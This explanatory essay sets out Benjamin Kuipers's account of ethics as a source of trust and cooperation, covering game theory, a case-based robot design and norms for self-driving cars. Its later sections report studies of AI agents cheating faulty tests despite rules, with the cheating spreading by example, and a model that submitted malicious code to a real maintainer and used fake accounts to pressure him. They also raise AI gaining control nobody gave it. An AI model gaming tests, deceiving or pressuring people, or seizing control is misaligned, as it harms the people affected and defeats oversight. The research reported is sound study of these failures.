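# Benjamin Kuipers on trust, cooperation and ethics in AI agents

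## What does Kuipers say ethics is for?

Benjamin Kuipers is a computer scientist and emeritus professor at the University of Michigan who works on artificial intelligence and robotics. His account of ethics centers on trust. He argues that a society teaches its members ethics so that they will be trustworthy. People who can trust one another can cooperate, and cooperation produces the resources the society lives on. Robots and other AI systems now make their own decisions among people, as companies have long done, so Kuipers says they should be trustworthy too.

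Kuipers came to ethics late. After a mathematics degree at Swarthmore College, he went to MIT, where he worked under Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI. For most of the next five decades he studied commonsense knowledge, the things people know about space, objects and change without knowing how they know them. Robohub's *Benjamin Kuipers* lists among his results a model of the mental map people use to find their way and an algorithm for simulating physical systems in qualitative terms. His moral commitments are older than his writing on ethics. He was a conscientious objector during the Vietnam War, and Mackenzie recounts in *A Focus on Trust* that he gave up military funding for good once he saw that his only likely sponsors wanted his mapping work for cruise missiles. He calls the refusal a testimony, and Trinity News quotes him as saying that "a testimony has to be clear and visible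 to be useful". Near retirement he turned from problems with one decision-maker to problems with several, and decided that these were what ethics is about. His slides for a 2016 lecture, *Why and How Should Robots Behave Ethically?*, treat morality and trust as part of commonsense knowledge of the social world. In winter 2026 he was still teaching a course called "Ethics for AI and Robotics", and his *Reading Assignments for CSE/ROB 543* (2026) cover its 27 sessions.

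Kuipers set out the argument in four texts. In *How Can We Trust a Robot?* (2018), a review article for computer scientists, he outlines it and asks how an engineer might build a robot that follows social norms. The central text is *Perspectives on Ethics of AI* (2020), a chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*, where he defines the function of ethics and applies the definition to self-driving cars, companies that gather personal data and the distribution of wealth. In *Trust and Cooperation* (2022), he adds the evolutionary evidence and warns about decision models that leave out trust. *AI and Society* (2023) summarizes the argument in a few pages.

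### Trust, norms and positive-sum interaction

Kuipers defines an agent as anything, natural or artificial, that perceives its surroundings, builds an internal picture of them and acts on that picture to pursue goals. He leaves out the computers that pass packets across the internet because, although they coordinate very well, they have too little freedom of decision. He defines a society as a collection of agents that share an environment and interact. He also quotes the philosopher John Rawls, whose definition is narrower because it requires the members to recognise certain rules as binding.

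An interaction is positive-sum if it leaves the parties better off taken together. A voluntary sale is positive-sum because each side gets something it values more than what it gave. Theft is usually negative-sum, since the victim tends to lose more than the thief gains, and a fight can leave both sides worse off. Kuipers allows that violence may be necessary to defend against an attack, and that the defence is likely to be a cooperative project.

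Kuipers borrows his definition of trust from the management literature. Rousseau, Sitkin, Burt and Camerer defined it in 1998 as a state of mind in which a person is willing to be vulnerable to someone else because he expects good intentions or behaviour from them. One of Kuipers's examples is a barn-raising. A farmer who spends a day working on a neighbour's barn does so before receiving anything in return, and counts on the neighbour to help when his own barn needs raising.

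Most of the people anyone relies on are strangers, however, and for them Kuipers turns to social norms, the regularities of behaviour that members of a society can generally count on when they make plans. He calls keeping up a norm "a kind of cooperative project without specified partners". A café can leave condiments out because customers know not to pocket the extras. A painted stripe protects drivers from oncoming traffic as long as nearly everyone accepts the small sacrifice of staying on their own side, even when it is jammed. Kuipers counts laws, moral rules and conventions all as social norms. Philosophers distinguish these, but he groups them as a designer would, by their shared function of encouraging positive-sum interactions and discouraging negative-sum ones.

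### From ethical principles to a thriving society

Kuipers says that a society's ethical principles teach its members how to be trustworthy and how to recognise whether others are. Both are needed, because trust is useful only when the partner deserves it. Justified trust lets known partners pool their efforts and gain from division of labour, economies of scale and shared risk. It also lets strangers rely on norms, so they use fewer resources to protect themselves, fight off attacks and recover from losses. Kuipers calls this saving a "peace dividend". Trust also reduces the thinking people have to do, since a driver who trusts cross-traffic to stop at a red light need not plan for every car that might fail to. A society can use the resources it gains to defend itself and support its members, who pass its ethics on to the next generation.

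Successful cooperation also gives partners evidence of each other's trustworthiness, which makes the next project easier. Exploitation erodes trust, so people cooperate less and resources shrink, until the society can no longer overcome a crisis, such as Kuipers's example of climate change, that it could once have handled together.

In 2018 Kuipers wrote that his argument "inverts this usual dependency" between good behaviour and trust. On the usual view, morality is the foundation of good behaviour, and trust merely reflects how far one agent can rely on another to behave well. Kuipers starts from a society's need for resources. Cooperation supplies them, cooperation needs trust, and morality is a mechanism for producing trustworthy people. This reverses the explanation of why a society teaches morality, though in his account the teaching still comes first and trust still follows from conduct.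 A robot's designer can therefore ask what the people around the robot would want to count on without first settling which moral theory is true.

Kuipers therefore calls ethical behaviour "nonobvious self-interest". In the 2020 chapter, ethical behaviour benefits individuals by helping their society prosper. In 2022 he used the phrase more directly, for what a person gains by prudently accepting vulnerability to trustworthy partners. The 2022 version is stronger. A café will go on putting out sugar whether or not one customer takes a handful, so a share in the general prosperity gives that customer little reason to hold back. Game theorists study this conflict between individual and common gain through the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does.

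Kuipers says philosophers would call his position rule consequentialism. He judges by long-term results, namely the survival and thriving of the society, and does not ask whether an act is right or wrong in itself. "Rule" means that he evaluates the whole set of principles a society adopts rather than single decisions. Utilitarians also judge by results, but they add up the good of every individual, and in the standard version they judge each action by whether it produces the most good. Kuipers objects that such sums can rank caring for one's own family below spending the same resources on distant strangers, and can justify repellent acts by the greater good.

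Kuipers's own measure, whether a society thrives, takes decades or centuries to apply, and he admits that it is of little use to a person deciding what to do. Individuals need short principles that they can learn and teach. Virtues, duties and utilities are ways of expressing such principles, and he treats the philosophical theories built on them as complementary. Kuipers is less clear about what thriving consists of. He gives no formula, but writes that over long stretches of history societies have become stronger, safer, healthier, wealthier and "more just and inclusive for their members". Calling a society just or inclusive is already a moral judgment, so a reader cannot tell whether justice is part of the measure or one of the things to be measured.

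### Evidence from evolution and anthropology

Kuipers supports the chain with other people's research on how humans came to cooperate. The psychologist Michael Tomasello's group gave similar tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-and-a-half-year-old children. The children resembled the apes in their grasp of space, objects and causes, but differed dramatically in social understanding and cooperation. Tomasello attributes the difference to a capacity to form a shared "we". For example, when two hunters pursue an antelope, one chasing and one spearing, each owes it to the pair to fill a role and may claim a share of the meat. He thinks this capacity arose about 400,000 years ago, when a changing climate made food scarcer, and extended to whole communities with common norms about 100,000 years ago, when human groups were competing with one another. Unlike the test results, these dates and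 pressures are his reconstruction.

Kuipers turns to cultural evolution because genes change too slowly to account for the changes of the last ten thousand years. Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd argue that beliefs spread when the people who hold them survive, or gain enough standing for others to imitate them. Joseph Henrich adds that such learning accumulates, until a group has techniques that no member could have invented in a lifetime. Kuipers treats ethics as part of this inheritance, selected for how well it makes a society cooperate. He gives human sacrifice among the Aztec and Inca as an example of beliefs that die out because of the harm they do. The example is awkward because the Spanish conquest ended both empires, so the practice may have disappeared because its holders lost a war.

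The most direct test of a tie between morality and cooperation comes from anthropology. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) derived seven kinds of cooperation from game theory: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, bravery, deference to superiors, fair division of disputed goods, and respect for property. They predicted that people everywhere would regard all seven as good. They then read 3,460 paragraphs of ethnography on 60 societies, chosen to represent the world's regions, and recorded each passage that praised or condemned one of the seven. Of the 962 judgments they found, 961 were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk of the Pacific, who could admire open theft as a show of dominance.

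In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) used software to extend the survey to 256 societies. They listed words associated with each kind of cooperation and counted them in paragraphs that the archive had indexed under ethics. The table gives the share of societies in which each study found each value.

| Kind of cooperation | Curry and colleagues: 60 societies, read by hand | Alfano and colleagues: the same 60, by word count | Alfano and colleagues: 196 more, by word count |
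|---|---|---|---|
| Helping kin | 78% | 88% | 78% |
| Helping one's group | 73% | 95% | 88% |
| Reciprocity | 72% | 88% | 69% |
| Bravery (later study: or generosity) | 53% | 92% | 78% |
| Deference | 58% | 92% | 81% |
| Fair division | 15% | 58% | 43% |
| Property | 90% | 85% | 76% |

The word counts are too high. For family duty, the software flagged 579 paragraphs, of which only 110 were correct, while human readers had found 138. Alfano and colleagues argue that the error is about the same size in both groups of societies, so the true shares in the other 196 probably resemble those in the original 60. That is plausible, but Curry worked on both studies, and the second uses the first's categories. The figure for fairness may be low partly because the first team counted only divisions that settled or prevented a dispute and left out general praise of sharing.

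Kuipers takes the result as support for the first link in the chain, that societies teach their members that cooperating is good. Neither team measured trust or asked whether societies that teach these values more firmly end up with more resources. For those links, he relies on the evolutionary argument and on histories of societies that collapsed.

### Is ethics only for cooperation?

Finding that people moralise cooperation does not show that they moralise nothing else, as the psychologist Paul Bloom pointed out in a comment printed with the study by Curry and colleagues. He wrote that people everywhere care how others treat the dead, and that no culture is indifferent to sexual conduct. When a man has sex with a pig, people are hardly outraged because he is a bad cooperator. The philosopher Allen Buchanan uses the name "Cooperation Dogma" for the claim that morality is only a device for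 cooperation. He accepts that moralities began as aids to cooperation and remain essential to it, but objects that some have since become more than that.

Kuipers sides with Buchanan, and says that Curry and colleagues fell into the trap deliberately. His own claim in 2022 is that ethics "among other things" encourages trust, which encourages cooperation. This is weaker than his claim in the 2020 chapter, where he summed up ethics as a set of beliefs that a society conveys to its members to encourage positive-sum interactions, and mentioned no other functions. He also tries to explain some of the hard cases in terms of cooperation. He argues that caring for the disabled, or for the bodies of fallen comrades, spends resources on people who can contribute nothing, but assures everyone else that the community will stand by them too, which makes them more willing to join a dangerous hunt or a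 war. This explains the case of fallen comrades well, but does little to explain Bloom's pig. The weaker claim is easier to defend, but its drawback is that an agent could then be entirely trustworthy as a partner and still do wrong.

Karen Cook, Russell Hardin and Margaret Levi argued in *Cooperation Without Trust?* (2005) that much successful cooperation involves no trust. By trust they mean a relation in which one party to some extent adopts the other's interests as its own. Kuipers replies that this definition is much narrower than his, under which anyone who cooperates voluntarily accepts vulnerability and therefore trusts. He sets aside coerced cooperation because a credible threat of punishment removes the risk.

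The reply succeeds largely because it relies on a broad definition of trust. Rousseau and her co-authors include expectations about another's intentions *or behaviour*, so a merchant who expects payment only because the buyer fears a lawsuit also counts as trusting. That leaves a version of Cook, Hardin and Levi's question, which is how much of the reliability comes from ethics and how much from courts and fines. Kuipers cites legal scholars who attribute most of it to voluntary compliance. His case for ethics as the source of trust depends on their being right, since a society that could get the same reliability from enforcement would have less need to teach ethics.

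### The problem of outsiders

A norm can build trust within a group at the expense of everyone else. Customs of dress, speech and table manners show who belongs, and members presume each other trustworthy. Kuipers acknowledges that this presumption also encourages discrimination and racism against outsiders. The ethnographies support him. The instructions that Curry and colleagues gave their coders list not stealing "from your group at least" under respect for property, and Alfano and colleagues found a Bedouin saying that taking an enemy's cattle is an exploit to be proud of. Kuipers also quotes Darwin, who imagined a tribe of sympathetic and faithful members that succeeds by conquering its neighbours.

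If an ethical system is judged by whether its society survives and thrives, it is hard to see how one could fault a society that thrives on plunder or slavery. Kuipers conceded in 2023 that trust, cooperation and a strong society "are no guarantee that the society's actions toward others are good", especially by today's standards. He adds that ethics changes over time through cultural evolution. But judging a society by today's standards is different from judging it by whether it survives and thrives, and calling a change in ethics progress requires some measure other than success.

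His thin definition of society partly solves this problem. If any agents who share an environment and interact make up a society, then slaves and plundered neighbours belong to it whatever their masters believe, and robbing them is a negative-sum interaction within it whenever they lose more than the exploiters gain. The definition doesn't help when the victims lose less than the exploiters gain. Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", which Kuipers suggests to his students, describes a city that survives and thrives, but whose happiness depends on the misery of a single child. Kuipers faults utilitarianism for excusing repellent acts in the name of the greater good. His own measure is open to the same complaint unless thriving already includes justice to each member, in which case he needs an account of justice from somewhere else.

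## Why does he think maximizing one's own utility destroys trust, and does his repair work?

Engineers who want a machine to choose between actions often give it a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number according to how much the agent prefers it. When an action's outcome is uncertain, its expected utility is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In the standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, a rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. Game theory extends this method to several agents who each maximize their own utility. Its solutions are Nash equilibria, which are sets of choices, one per player, where no player can gain by changing only their own choice. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone, and Kuipers uses the Prisoner's Dilemma to argue that selfish utility functions lead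 to such results by leaving no room for trust.

### The dilemma in years of jail

In the version Kuipers used in 2022, the police separate two partners in crime and offer each the same deal. A prisoner who testifies against a silent partner goes free, and the partner serves four years. Each serves one year if both stay silent and three if both testify. A prisoner's utility is minus the number of years he serves.

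If your partner stays silent, you serve one year for silence and none for betrayal. If he betrays you, you serve four years for silence and three for betrayal. Betrayal shortens your sentence by a year in both cases, and your partner can reason the same way, so you both betray and serve six years between you, the worst total of the four possible outcomes. Mutual betrayal is the game's only Nash equilibrium. Mutual silence is not one, because either player could gain by switching.

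Trusting your partner doesn't make silence the better choice. If you think there is a 90% chance that your partner will stay silent, your expected utility is −1.3 for silence and −0.3 for betrayal. At 10%, the figures are −3.7 and −2.7. Betrayal is better by one year at every probability, so you have as much reason to betray a partner you are certain is loyal as one you expect to betray you.

Kuipers extended the point to groups in 2018 with the Public Goods Game. Players pay into a pot, which grows by some factor, and then everyone takes an equal share, including those who paid nothing. If four players hold $10 each and the pot doubles, each ends with $20 when all pay in. If one player keeps his $10 while the others pay, he ends with $25 and the others end with $15 each. Each dollar returns only 50 cents to the person who paid it, so at the Nash equilibrium nobody pays and everyone stays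 at $10.

### A reward for being trustworthy

Kuipers blames the result on the model's utilities, which count only jail time and give no weight to being someone a partner can rely on. His repair adds 1 to a player's utility for cooperating (staying silent) and subtracts 1 for betraying.

| Choices | Years of jail (you, partner) | With the added term (you, partner) |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay silent | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
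| You betray, your partner stays silent | (0, −4) | (−1, −3) |
| You stay silent, your partner betrays | (−4, 0) | (−3, −1) |
| Both betray | (−3, −3) | (−4, −4) |

If your partner stays silent, you now get 0 for staying silent and −1 for betraying them. If your partner betrays you, you get −3 for staying silent and −4 for betraying them. Silence is better either way, so two players who each maximize their own utility both stay silent.

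The repair works only if the added term is large enough. If the reward and the penalty are both *t*, betraying sacrifices 2*t* relative to cooperating, so cooperating is the better choice only when 2*t* is larger than the gain from betrayal. In the jail game that gain is always one year, so *t* must exceed 0.5. Kuipers sets it to 1, which is more than enough.

In 2023 Kuipers replaced the prisoners with partners who earn rewards. Two cooperators get 3 each and two betrayers get 1 each, while a player who betrays a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with nothing. Betraying a cooperator now earns 2 more than cooperating, so *t* must exceed 1 to make cooperation the better choice. With the previous year's values of +1 and −1, a player facing a cooperator gets 4 either way and has no reason to prefer cooperation. If *t* is only 0.75, a player does best to betray a cooperator (4.25 against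 3.75) and to cooperate with a betrayer (0.75 against 0.25). Unless the players choose at random, the only equilibria are then those in which one exploits the other.

Kuipers admits in the same paper that the strategy is "not robust to the choice of reward and penalty values". If every jail term were ten times as long, betrayal would save ten years and *t* would have to exceed 5. So if a designer fixes the reward in advance, the machine is trustworthy only while the stakes are low enough.

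Trust also matters very little in the repaired game. A player now does better to stay silent even when certain of betrayal, so the choice no longer depends on what the player expects the partner to do. The added term produces a trustworthy player, but Kuipers's account also needs players who can tell whether a partner deserves trust, and the model does not represent that skill.

### Is it still the Prisoner's Dilemma?

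A game theorist will object that different payoffs make a different game. The objection rests on John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's proof, in their founding book on game theory, that for any agent with consistent preferences, some utility function ranks outcomes as the agent does. Utilities in this sense already count everything the agent cares about, including loyalty. If a prisoner would rather serve a year than betray a friend, the utilities in the table's middle column were never his, so his silence is no evidence against the reasoning that starts from them.

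Kuipers replies that "this is exactly the point". He cites the same theorem, and adds that an agent's real utility function may not be the one in the problem statement. If the players in a model end up with an outcome obviously worse than the alternatives, he concludes that the model probably omits something. So he and the game theorist agree on the mathematics. In 2018 he granted that a utility function can express a preference for equality or for everyone's welfare, but complained that in practice it usually represents one agent's own reward. His charge that utility maximization destroys trust is therefore a charge against selfish utility functions.

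By 2023 he had dropped the "probably" and wrote that such a model "must be incorrect". That goes too far, because two firms that care only about their own catch can fish a lake empty, and a model that predicts this is a good model. The remedy is to change the firms or the rules they fish under. But Kuipers's advice is sound for a robot's designer, who decides what the robot will value.

He is less convincing against critics who want utilities to include only objective quantities such as money or jail time. He compares trustworthiness to character in poker, where a player who cannot judge an opponent's willingness to bluff will play badly. But a poker player who expects a bluff changes only the probabilities in the calculation, and the utilities are still amounts of money. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, better probabilities don't change the best choice, so the comparison gives no reason to put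 trustworthiness into the utilities.

### Repeated games and reputation

Many researchers explain cooperation by having the players meet repeatedly, without changing what they want. Under the 2023 rewards, a player might face a partner who cooperates until betrayed, then betrays in every later round. If there is an even chance of another round each time, steady cooperation is worth 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 and so on, while immediate betrayal is worth 5 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on. Both add up to 6. If the chance of another round is any higher, a purely selfish player does better by cooperating. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two computer tournaments of the repeated game, and both were won by Tit for Tat, a program that cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move.

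Kuipers calls these results fragile. If both players know which round is the last, betraying in it can't lose them any later cooperation, so both betray. Since both expect this, they also have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The models are also tractable only if the players repeat the same game, and he finds the models' assumptions about memory and inference implausible.

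Reputation extends the explanation to strangers, since a person who lets down one partner may lose the next. But its effect on cooperation depends on how people judge those who help or refuse someone in bad standing, as Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) found in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*. They gave 21 language models 43,200 short scenarios in which one person helped another or refused to, and asked whether the first person was good or bad. Nearly all the models approved of helping people in good standing and disapproved of refusing them, but they disagreed about how to judge the same actions toward people in bad standing. The researchers also simulated populations of 100 simple agents who judged one another by such rules and tended to imitate the more successful agents. Cooperation reached about 96% under a rule that approves of refusing people in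 bad standing and condemns helping them, but only about 24% under a rule that condemns both.

Only one model, Llama 3.3 70B, came close to the most successful rule. When the simulated agents kept private opinions of one another instead of sharing one public reputation, cooperation under that model's rule dropped almost to zero. The language models in this study only judged and never had to cooperate, but the simulations support Kuipers's complaint.

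Yet he depends on the same mechanism. He says trustworthiness is in a person's own interest because a victim's trust returns slowly, if at all, and a bad reputation leaves the exploiter with fewer chances to cooperate later. Those are the payoffs of a repeated game. If the added term stands for them, its proper size depends on how likely the players are to meet again and how fast reputations spread, so the fragility returns. The term could instead stand for a conscience that a society has taught its members. That can work in a single meeting with a stranger, but it is odd to call it "self-interest".

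### How people treat strangers, and bots

Experiments with strangers help separate the two readings, because a selfish player has no future dealings with the other person to protect. In *Perspectives on Ethics of AI*, Kuipers cites the Ultimatum Game. One player proposes how to divide $100, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. If both wanted only money, the first would offer $1 and the second would accept. But people usually offer $40 to $50, and tend to refuse anything below about $30.

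The refusals are good evidence that people care about more than money. The offers are weaker evidence, since a selfish player who foresees refusals would also offer $30 or more. The game also doesn't fit well with Kuipers's argument about bad outcomes, because the players still share the full $100 at the Nash equilibrium and lose it only if an offer is refused.

Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues tested trust more directly in *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives* (2025), with 675 people and bots running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In each round, a selector could keep 10 points or give them to one of two candidates. The points tripled when handed over, and each candidate stated how many of the 30 to return if chosen. The selector could first ask both candidates a question. The same three players never met twice, and nobody carried a personal reputation from round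 to round. A selfish candidate would return nothing, and a selector who expected that would keep the points. Yet in groups without bots, selectors handed over the points 93% of the time, and candidates returned 12.3 points on average. This is hard to explain by the prospect of meeting again, unless people carry habits from everyday life into the laboratory.

The bots returned 19.1 points, though they had no use for the points they gave up. Their generosity gave them no advantage when selectors did not know that some candidates were bots. Selectors chose bots and humans about equally often and expected only 13.7 points from a bot. They also gradually came to expect too much of humans, and by the last round they expected 13.7 points from human candidates, who returned 9.7. In a second study, labels showed who was a bot, and selectors chose humans 59% of the time in the first two rounds but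 42% in the last five. Kuipers's "nonobvious self-interest" therefore depends on others being able to identify trustworthy agents, because otherwise less trustworthy agents get some of the credit.

The human candidates became no more generous alongside the bots. That is a little discouraging for Kuipers's repair, since an agent with a large enough added term cooperates whatever anyone else does, much as these bots did. Repeated contact may help. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that in repeated dilemmas, partners with a fixed habit of cooperating can stabilise cooperation even among more self-interested people.

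### Does tolerated exploitation spread?

Kuipers also fears that exploitation will spread once it becomes customary. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested something close to this in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, most of them running on one OpenAI model. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade code written to fool a test and told agents to report any task they could not complete. Only 7% of agents working alone broke the rule. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

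Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection. An AI reviewer turned down all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Warnings from honest agents helped more, but mainly if they came before the cheat was accepted. Vaid also planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the work of six neighbours. The share who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. But on the next problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

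A tolerated violation can therefore spread by example among machines. In Vaid's experiments, the agents cheated a test and no partner lost anything, so the experiments do not test the next step in Kuipers's argument, in which victims withdraw their trust and cooperation shrinks. Some of the copying may also have been learning, since the agents could see in the record how to pass a test that honest code failed. Some models also resist the example. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

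One smaller result is closer to Kuipers's point about utility functions. When Vaid told lone agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, although the instructions still forbade it. Only 4 of 68 cheated in a comparison group whose agents had an empty team record and were not told what would be accepted. Giving agents a narrow measure of success was enough to make many of them break a rule they had just read.

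### From bad models to a society in danger

Kuipers sees the Prisoner's Dilemma as one case of a general problem with models, which have to omit nearly everything about the world to be usable. A model that ignores air resistance is safe for a jump off a garage roof, but someone who used it for a jump from an aeroplane would see no use for a parachute. In a real case, an insurance company measured how ill patients were by the cost of their treatment, so its model underestimated the illness of minority patients, who had received less treatment for the same illness. His other main example is the self-driving car that can only choose whom to kill. He thinks a model that omits trust may be uniquely harmful, because its user deliberately exploits the people who made themselves vulnerable. If enough people and organisations decide this way, he expects trust to erode across society.

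Climate change is the threat he has most in mind. Cutting emissions resembles the Public Goods Game, since each country pays for its own cuts and shares the benefit with all the others. Kuipers believes that it is too late for a genuine solution, that limiting the damage will take a great deal of cooperation between nations, and that some nations will exploit that cooperation. He writes that "nobody knows" whether it can be done. The link between this threat and selfish decision models is the least supported part of his argument. He does not measure how far those models have reduced trust, and he acknowledges that scholars dispute the sudden collapses of past societies. Even if trust had never declined, climate cooperation could fail because each country gains by leaving the cost to others.

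He thinks the danger from AI is "super-power" rather than superintelligence. Even a system well below human intelligence would have super-power if people put it in charge of nuclear weapons. He also doubts that AI will improve itself at an ever-increasing rate. He says people who predict this pay too little attention to how scarce resources slow growth, and to systems in which tiny initial differences make the future unpredictable.

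The slowdown has not come so far. Outside evaluators spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's research for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they saw no obvious bottleneck over the next year. Their estimate of the pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one, depending on the analysis, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A doubled pace is far from an explosion, and scarce resources may still slow it. Kuipers's warning about power applies at any level of intelligence, but it assumes that people decide what an AI controls, and a capable enough system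 might gain control that nobody gave it.

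## How could a robot show that it deserves trust?

Kuipers thinks a machine should earn whatever power people give it. In Robohub's *Beyond Asimov* (2016), he wrote that people must first make sure it has responded well to a wide enough range of situations. Trust grows slowly through such experience, and a single bad decision can destroy it. A robot needs sound judgment to build a good record, and in 2018 Kuipers sketched how engineers might give it that judgment.

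Kuipers starts from three demands on an agent that makes moral decisions. It must often decide quickly, as a driver must when a child runs into the road. It must handle endlessly complex situations, where any short description misses some of what makes an act right in one case and wrong in another. It must also keep learning from its own experience, from watching others and from what people tell it.

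### Why he combines three moral theories

Kuipers's design combines duties, utilities and virtues because he thinks no theory built on only one of them can meet all three demands.

Engineers can write duties as rules, which a computer can apply quickly and cite as its reasons. But rules have exceptions and unintended consequences. Isaac Asimov's fictional robots must never injure people or let them come to harm. In the story "Liar!", a telepathic robot obeys by telling people what they want to hear, and the truth hurts them more when it comes out. Rules also depend on concepts that a robot may lack. Forbidding a military robot to shoot non-combatants achieves little if it can't tell who they are.

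Kuipers concludes that calculating expected utility takes too long to guide an urgent decision, though it can help to judge one afterwards. To analyse a medical decision this way, experts list the possible outcomes, search the literature for probabilities and interview the patient about how much each outcome matters. They then check how far the answer depends on their estimates.

Virtue ethics treats good conduct as a skill learned through practice, like carpentry. A learner imitates good examples and avoids bad ones, and enough examples can capture distinctions too intricate for any rule. Kuipers is less explicit about this approach's weaknesses, but his design suggests that a beginner has too few examples and that a very detailed example rarely matches a new situation.

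### A memory of cases

The robot in Kuipers's design stores its ethical knowledge as cases, written ⟨S, A, S′, v⟩. S is a situation, A is the action someone took, S′ is the situation that resulted, and v is an evaluation of the whole episode. In his example, two people, P and Q, are in conflict, and the robot has stored two cases.

| Situation (S) | Action (A) | Result (S′) | Evaluation (v) |
|---|---|---|---|
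| P and Q are fighting | P kills Q | Q is dead | Bad |
| P and Q are arguing | They reach an agreement | Both are alive | Good |

The robot first retrieves the stored cases most similar to the current situation and adapts their actions. This step has to be fast. If the conflict resembles both cases, the robot should avoid the killing and work toward an agreement. It may also act first to make the situation less like a fight and more like an argument, for example by separating the two people.

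After acting, the robot has time to evaluate the result and store the episode as a new case. As similar cases accumulate over a much longer period, the robot can work out which features matter and condense the cases into a rule. The first case in the table becomes a story like that of Cain and Abel when most of its detail is removed, and the commandment not to kill when even more is removed. The commandment applies to far more situations than a detailed memory does, but it makes it harder to tell murder from self-defence.

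The robot must also explain its decisions. Others can learn from its explanation of a good decision, and explaining a bad one gives the robot a chance to notice the mistake and listeners a chance to correct it. Kuipers expects explanations to change societies too, as a new moral view passes from person to person until the consensus shifts.

Whether the robot acts ethically depends mostly on how it evaluates past episodes, and Kuipers says little about how it would do this. He suggests using utilitarian reasoning to judge past outcomes, although he faults utilitarianism for justifying repellent acts. If the robot labels such an act "good", it will imitate the act next time without calculating. Outcomes can also mislead it. If a driver speeds past a row of parked cars and hits nobody, a robot that stored the episode as good would learn to speed.

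Kuipers presents the design as a sketch and reports no working system. He lists several open problems, including whether "before" and "after" are enough to describe a moral act, how a robot could learn a new concept such as self-defence, and when one robot can copy another's expertise.

### What language models changed

Language models have made the problem of concepts much easier. Developers train them on vast amounts of text, full of rules, stories and arguments about conduct, and then on written principles and examples of good and bad answers. Such a model can usually tell from a description whether two people are arguing or fighting, without an engineer having to define either word. But its knowledge is spread across billions of numbers, not stored as a list of cases that someone could inspect, so it is hard to find out which examples led to a decision.

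A model may also know that an act is harmful and do it anyway. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software maintainer during a cybersecurity test and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They also found that it gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated.

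Kuipers's design would need to prevent both failures. A correct evaluation is useful only if it controls what the robot does, and an explanation helps others correct the robot only if it gives the real reason for the decision.

### Norms for a self-driving car

In *Perspectives on Ethics of AI*, Kuipers asks which norms people would want to count on before sharing the road with self-driving cars. He numbers his proposals:

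- **SN-0:** A robot never harms a human being.
- **SN-1:** A robot never harms a human being deliberately.
- **SN-2:** A robot is no more likely to harm someone by accident than a skilled and alert human would be in the same situation.
- **SN-3:** A robot learns to foresee Deadly Dilemmas and avoid them.

Kuipers rejects SN-0 because nobody can guarantee that a car will never have an accident, and keeps the other three. He calls an emergency in which the car can only choose whom to kill, for example a pedestrian or its own passengers, a Deadly Dilemma. Either policy would reduce trust in the car. The public has reason to keep it off the roads if it would kill the pedestrian, and few people will buy it if it would kill its passengers.

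Kuipers replies that a car can never be certain it faces such a choice, because its sensors are imperfect and their readings fit many slightly different situations. In most of these, he argues, the car can still avoid killing anyone, so a near miss is far more likely than a true dilemma. Suppose that 99 of every 100 apparent dilemmas are near misses in which hard braking would save everyone. A car that drove into a wall each time to spare the pedestrian would needlessly injure its passengers 99 times. Kuipers therefore recommends braking immediately and steering to reduce the risk of injury. He gives no figures for how rare true dilemmas are, but his argument holds as long as they are rare among the emergencies a car detects.

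Some people may want robots to follow a rule other than SN-1. Kuipers cites an experiment by Bertram Malle and colleagues on such dilemmas, in which people blamed robots for not making the utilitarian choice but blamed humans for making it. If norms should reflect what people want to count on, this is evidence against an absolute ban on deliberate harm by robots. It is weaker evidence about how cars should act on real roads, where it would seldom be clear that killing one person would save others.

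### The upstream decision point

Kuipers's main advice is to act before the emergency. The upstream decision point is the earlier moment when a different choice would have prevented the dilemma, such as when a street narrows and the driver could slow down. Beginners learn to look for such moments. For example, if a ball bounces into the road, a good driver brakes because a child may be running after it.

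Suppose a pedestrian steps out 15 m ahead of a car that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), the car covers 6.9 m before it starts to brake, which leaves 8.1 m. The square of its speed at impact is 13.9² − 2 × 7 × 8.1, or about 80, so it hits the pedestrian at roughly 9 m/s (32 km/h). At 30 km/h, the car travels 4.2 m before braking and 5 m while braking, and stops about 6 m before reaching the pedestrian. It could stop in time from any speed up to about 41 km/h.

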